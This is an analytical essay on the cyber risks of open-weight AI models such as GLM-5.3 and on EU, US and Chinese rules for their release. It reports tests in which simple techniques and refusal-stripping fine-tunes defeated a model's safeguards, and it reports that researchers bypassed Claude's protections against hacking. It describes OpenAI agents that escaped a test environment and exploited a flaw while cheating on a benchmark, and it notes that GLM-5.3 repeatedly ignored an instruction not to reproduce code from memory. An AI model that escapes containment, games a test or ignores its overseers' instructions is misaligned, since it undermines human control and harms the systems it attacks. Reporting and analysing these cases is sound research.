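Anthropic found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to defeat. The model refused openly malicious requests, but simple techniques got it to cooperate in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The 100% figure came from a copy whose refusals Anthropic had removed. That copy kept broadly the same scientific ability. Kumari notes that several developers published similar copies within days of the launch. The same techniques failed against Claude in Anthropic's tests, though nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights.

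Tom's Hardware thought the finding about refusals was unsurprising, since modified copies of open models are common, and pointed out that running a model of this size takes an enormous amount of computing power. Modified copies are indeed common, but that does not make this model less dangerous, because a missing safeguard matters more as models get better at hacking. The computing requirement is something of an obstacle for a lone amateur, but less of one for a criminal group that can rent servers or for anyone for whom the smaller Flash version is good enough.

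### What other testers found

CAISI's September assessment rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released, about four months behind the American frontier. Kumari explains that the comparison included American models available only to vetted users. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These findings, from two government bodies with no commercial stake, support Anthropic's claim that the model was a large advance for open weights.

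The security company Irregular tested a different skill, carrying an attack through many dependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 scenarios in one evaluation and 12 of 12 in another, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The scores are not strictly comparable because the sets of scenarios differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at writing an attack on a single piece of software but probably much further behind at running a whole operation.

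Irregular also found that code recalled from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it reviewed in which the model looked for flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security reports that closed models rely on memory too, so this may inflate all models' scores. Memory could also have helped on ExploitBench, whose flaws are in public code, but it cannot fully explain the discovery of previously unknown flaws. Irregular also found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. This matters to defenders because a model that ignores an instruction during a test may also ignore a limit on which machines it is allowed to touch.

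None of these tests counted real attacks. Attackers were using open tools before GLM-5.3 launched. Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives a reason to expect more such attacks. Hackers who use a closed model expose their targets and methods to its provider, and Saxe thinks this has held attackers back. Open weights remove that risk. If he is right, an open model can add danger even when a closed one is equally capable and no better at refusing, but he is inferring the motives of attackers, who do not publish their reasons.

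### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known example of defensive use came a month before GLM-5.3, when Hugging Face's staff were investigating the July break-in. Closed models blocked their work, so they turned to open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and exploited an unknown flaw while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

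The incident proves that safeguards on closed models can fail defenders when they most need help. In this case, the attacker was itself running on closed models. The incident also shows that weak refusals can be useful, since the permissiveness that Anthropic criticised in GLM-5.3 made its predecessor helpful in an emergency.

Hugging Face's account is much weaker evidence that defenders in general need open weights. Hugging Face has engineers who work with such models every day, and a hospital or town council under attack usually does not. Its business is also built on open models, although that does not make its account wrong. A closed developer could fix much of the problem by approving security staff in advance, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Participants in that programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But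 defenders need approval before an attack begins, and small teams are the most likely to be left out. Records of how often closed models refuse genuine defenders, and how long approval takes, would be better evidence than another anecdote from either side.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, less than two weeks after that break-in, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter to Washington. According to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware), the letter appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter does not mention China. It asks the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and compares open weights with the open-source software of the 1980s, which met similar scepticism and later became part of the internet's foundations.

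The signatories argued that open models give start-ups affordable access and strengthen American leadership. They wrote that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because closed models can also be breached or misused. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang added that open models improve cybersecurity and let countries control their own systems, and that the world needs both open and closed models at the frontier.

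In his reply, Dario Amodei opposed a blanket ban. He objected to releasing the weights of the most capable models, because a developer cannot revoke or update them after release. Anthropic accordingly limited its September recommendations to independent government testing of sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and safeguards on models with advanced hacking skills.

Both sides had money at stake. The letter's 25 original signatories included Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Hugging Face, Meta, Mistral and Reflection, which distribute or make open models. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed, would gain most from a crackdown. Anthropic was also considering selling shares to the public, and a free rival to its most restricted model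 was unlikely to help the sale. But by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*.

Nvidia answered Amodei that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems" (Axios). That is correct, as the Hugging Face attack illustrates, but OpenAI could stop its own agents, whereas Z.ai cannot stop a copy of GLM-5.3 on someone else's server. Amodei's argument is also incomplete, because American limits on domestic developers would not have delayed a model from Beijing. Testing helps only if it happens before release and the developer is willing to wait for the result, which in this case depended on Z.ai or the Chinese government.

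### Whether a few months is enough to repair software

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, so the participants in Project Glasswing had about four months.

Finding a flaw is only the first step. Someone has to write a repair and test it, and then every user has to install it. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws at the start, and every *h* months they finish repairing half of those that remain. After a lag of *L* months, the number still open is

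$$N=10{,}000\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{L/h}$$

With invented repair speeds, AISI's shortest and longest lags give these results:

| Time to repair half the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 625 | 78 |
| 3 months | about 3,970 | about 1,980 |
| 6 months | about 6,300 | about 4,450 |

Software that updates itself, such as a browser, might belong in the first row, and equipment that somebody has to update by hand could easily belong in the last. Anthropic's researchers found exploitable flaws in browsers, wireless drivers and network devices. Over this range, how quickly flaws are fixed matters more than whether the lag is four months or seven.

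Attackers can also learn where a flaw was from the published fix. GLM-5.3-Flash built its $20.40 attack in eight hours using only public information, and many organisations take far longer than that to install an update. The lag hardly matters for those flaws, because the dangerous period begins when the fix comes out.

The months before a comparable open model is released are therefore useful, mainly to large software makers that can use a restricted model and send updates automatically. Small organisations outside the approved group get little direct benefit, and may first get a model of this quality when its weights are published, at the same time as attackers.

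## Rules for open weights in the European Union and the United States

A government can require a developer to test a model or delay its release before the weights are public. After that, it can act only on the people and companies it can find. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts some open models from part of these duties. In late 2026 the United States had no comparable federal law and relied on voluntary testing and export controls.

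### The European exemption

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission enforces this part of the Act. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, which is far more than BERT took.

The duties depend on how the developer releases the model and on whether it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through society:

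| Duty | Closed model | Open model with a qualifying licence | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
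| Test for and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

The exemption is based on the idea that publication already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. Weights do not reveal which texts a developer used for training, so developers must still meet the duties on copyright and training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. It may require credit to the developer and include reasonable safety restrictions, but the guidelines do not allow it to ban commercial use, limit the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Apache 2.0, the licence of Meta's Muse Glimmer, meets these terms, but Llama's licence does not because it sets a limit of 700 million users. The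 EU's test is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition because the developer can keep its training code private.

### Olmo 3 and Kimi K3

The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the total is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust that weight.

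Training compute can also be estimated from chip time. The Allen Institute used about 1.4 million H100 hours for the Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usually used for training. Even if every chip had run at that speed throughout, the total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold. Because Olmo 3 is below the threshold and has a free licence, the Institute only has to meet the copyright and data duties.

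Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token and would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 very probably exceeds the threshold. In that case, Moonshot must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet every duty in the table. Even if K3 were below the threshold, it would not qualify for the exemption, because larger hosting companies need a separate agreement to sell access to it.

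The exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk, because letting people inspect a dangerous model does not make it safe. But the amount of computing used in training is a rough measure of danger. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations under the assumption used for Olmo. That is below the threshold, although OpenAI was worried enough to retrain the model as an attacker might. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it does not pose one.

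The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains that someone who significantly modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. The guidelines suggest setting the threshold at one third of the computing used for the original model. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals for $200 uses far less computing than that, even though few changes matter more to safety.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and therefore emphasises earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use them.

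### Recalling a model that people have copied

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order developers to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that came out before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

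If the Commission ordered Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, Moonshot could take down its own files and stop selling access in Europe. Banks and hospitals would probably stop using their copies, since they have lawyers and answer to regulators. But a criminal with the files on a two-terabyte disk could ignore the order, and someone outside the EU could upload them again. Llama's ban on military use similarly restrained American contractors more than Chinese army researchers.

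The Commission's powers are therefore more useful for influencing future releases than for dealing with models already released. The prospect of a fine gives a developer a reason to test properly and keep the evidence. This works best on companies that could lose European customers. It would be much harder to collect a fine from a foreign laboratory that publishes free weights and has no office or income in the EU.

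### Monitoring, then voluntary testing

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed gathering evidence, comparing it with warning signs chosen in advance, and acting if the risks grew.

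This position was reasonable when there was little evidence of added harm, but monitoring may reveal a model's dangers only after its developer has published the weights. The government can then tighten the rules for later models but cannot withdraw that one. Someone also has to decide beforehand which findings would change the policy.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA's review in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models that July. In June 2026 he signed a new order on the security risks of advanced AI, which led to a framework for voluntary government testing. Three unnamed people familiar with the framework said it would focus on the best models from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not cover open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp,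 Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

The government had still not published the framework's text on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The treatment of Chinese models is especially uncertain. From the account by Dahlkamp and colleagues, an open Chinese model would seem to fall outside the framework both because it is foreign and because it is open. The exemption is best regarded as a credible report that the public cannot yet check.

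One possible reason for an exemption was that open models were less capable than the best American models. Nine days after the report appeared, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview at writing attacks on software. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the industry's campaign for open weights went too far. The author agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to excuse their developers from reducing foreseeable risks.

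A voluntary review would not have bound Z.ai. It could have covered American open models, such as Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam, whose developers already run safety tests. A long review would be harder for small laboratories to manage, but limiting it to models above a minimum level of capability could exempt those laboratories and still cover some open models.

Congress may replace the voluntary system. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. Any such reporting rule could be hard to apply to open weights, because the developer of a downloaded model may never learn of an incident.

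### A label instead of a ban

In July 2026 the US administration had seemed ready to punish Chinese developers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought it was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Officials also discussed measures that would effectively ban Chinese open models.

The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. It also cites a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies. Nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey behind the letter said their products used open-weight models. The respondents were not a neutral sample, but their answers show which businesses a ban would hurt.

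By November officials were considering a milder plan, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cited three unnamed people. American companies that use Chinese models would have to disclose this on their websites. Airbnb, for example, would have to tell visitors that its customer service uses a Qwen model. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, but it was unclear whether it had much support or would become a formal rule. The House committees that investigated Chinese models the same month had also asked companies to keep records of the models in their products.

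The notice was meant to embarrass companies into switching models without restricting them. It would give customers little information about safety. A customer could not tell from the word "Qwen" whether Airbnb ran the model on its own servers or sent messages to China, or whether anyone had tested it. A model's origin can also be hard to trace. Anysphere built its programming model on Kimi, and a firm that uses software written with it might not know whether it had anything to disclose. Labels would work better if they listed the models a model was built on and described how the company ran it, whatever its country of origin.

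### Where export controls can act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right "chokepoints". The United States has tried controls at several such points since 2025.

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the rule applied only to closed models, and exempted any trained with fewer operations than the published model that had used the most. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that level would have been exempt. The exemption made sense because guarding a weaker model achieves little,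 but it meant one open release could lift the restriction on many closed models.

The Commerce Department believed no existing model had reached the limit. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The US government can also restrict access to hosted models. On 12 June 2026, after a report that researchers had bypassed the protections against hacking in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable came back on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited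 to approved American institutions.

The order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that it was also legally new, since the department had not previously treated access to a model as an export. The order gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models they could run themselves, which nobody else could switch off. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that such interruptions would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence on 13 June, the day after the order, and Lawfare describes this as the market's reply. Z.ai must have finished the model before the order, but the timing made the advantage of open weights obvious.

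Controls on chips affect an earlier stage, when models are trained. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China. The rule could make it harder to train the successor to Kimi K3, but it does not restrict K3 itself.

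WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about the legal basis for restricting remote access. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. The department also weakened the policy by licensing chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that by May it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

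Publication is the last point at which regulators can effectively control a model's weights. The United States could require its own developers to get a licence before releasing a very capable model, but the courts might block this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system in case they do.

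The US government has no power to restrict the release of weights by a laboratory in Beijing, but the Chinese government does. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports, and it required companies to register such exports immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is not obvious what counts as exporting a model. If China decided that posting weights online counts, it could slow the spread of Chinese open models more effectively than any American rule.

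Licensing cannot control who obtains a model's weights once they are public. An article in Just Security predicts that controls on open models will be porous, and recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risks rather than trying to keep particular people from obtaining public files.

### Three proposals

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published in November 2026, sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs restricted or gradual access, and the developer must postpone releasing a red one. The developer has to judge what a skilled attacker could get the model to do, who might use it and where, and how well society could cope. Because an attacker can change open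 weights, the threshold for considering a model dangerous should be lower for an open model than for a closed one.

The framework recommends weighing these factors together instead of setting a test for each. This allows for context, but two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Countries also differ in their ability to cope, while published weights are available in all of them at once. The framework cites Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3 as good practice, but the restrictions lasted less than five weeks and the model's refusals were easy to defeat. Restricting access reduces the risk only while the restrictions last, so a yellow model should stay restricted until there is evidence that it has become green.

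The leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company claiming this protection be required to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

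The Institute admits that few models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not too valuable to give away. If open models are about four months behind closed ones, most developers would have no reason to choose a model that a laboratory published a year after launch. To compete, the laboratory would have to give away models only a few months old, while customers were still paying for them. The companies might decide that the protection was not worth giving those models away. If they accepted, evaluators would come under pressure to pass models on schedule, and regulators would have to make sure that the companies did not use talks about security to discuss prices.

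Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, in which developers would have to demonstrate more safety to release a model more openly. Government safety institutes would help set the standards. Most models could still be fully open. Approved researchers could download the weights of riskier models, much as medical researchers apply for genetic data, and others could use those models in a protected environment without handling the files. Some models might never be open, and Özcan and colleagues accept that this could leave most of the world without access to them.

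The tier for approved researchers carries a risk of leaks, as Meta discovered with the first LLaMA. If each recipient had one chance in a thousand of leaking the files, a programme with 1,000 recipients would have a 63% chance of at least one leak. Keeping the weights on a protected server avoids this, but somebody has to pay for the server, and some research becomes harder. The authors also hoped that tamper-resistant training such as TAR would let developers open more capable models, but other teams have since found TAR easy to undo.

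| Proposal | Mechanism | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* | The developer assigns each model to a zone that determines its release | Worst-case testing, and delay for yellow and red models | The developer judges its own model |
| Manhattan Institute | Antitrust protection in return for scheduled, independently tested releases | Lost sales for the laboratories, weaker antitrust law for everyone else | Few models are both competitive and safe to publish |
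| Özcan and colleagues | Access widens as a developer demonstrates safety | Testing institutes, user checks and secure servers | Countries must agree on standards, and downloads can leak |

GLM-5.3 is a useful test of all three. Its developer, Z.ai, already supported the zones, but nobody could overrule the company if it chose the wrong one. The American trade would not have applied to a Chinese company, though it might have given customers an alternative. The tiers could have delayed the release of the weights further, but only if China had adopted the same standard. Özcan and colleagues saw this problem in 2025, when Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it might help with weapons, while DeepSeek published a model that outscored it on general benchmarks.
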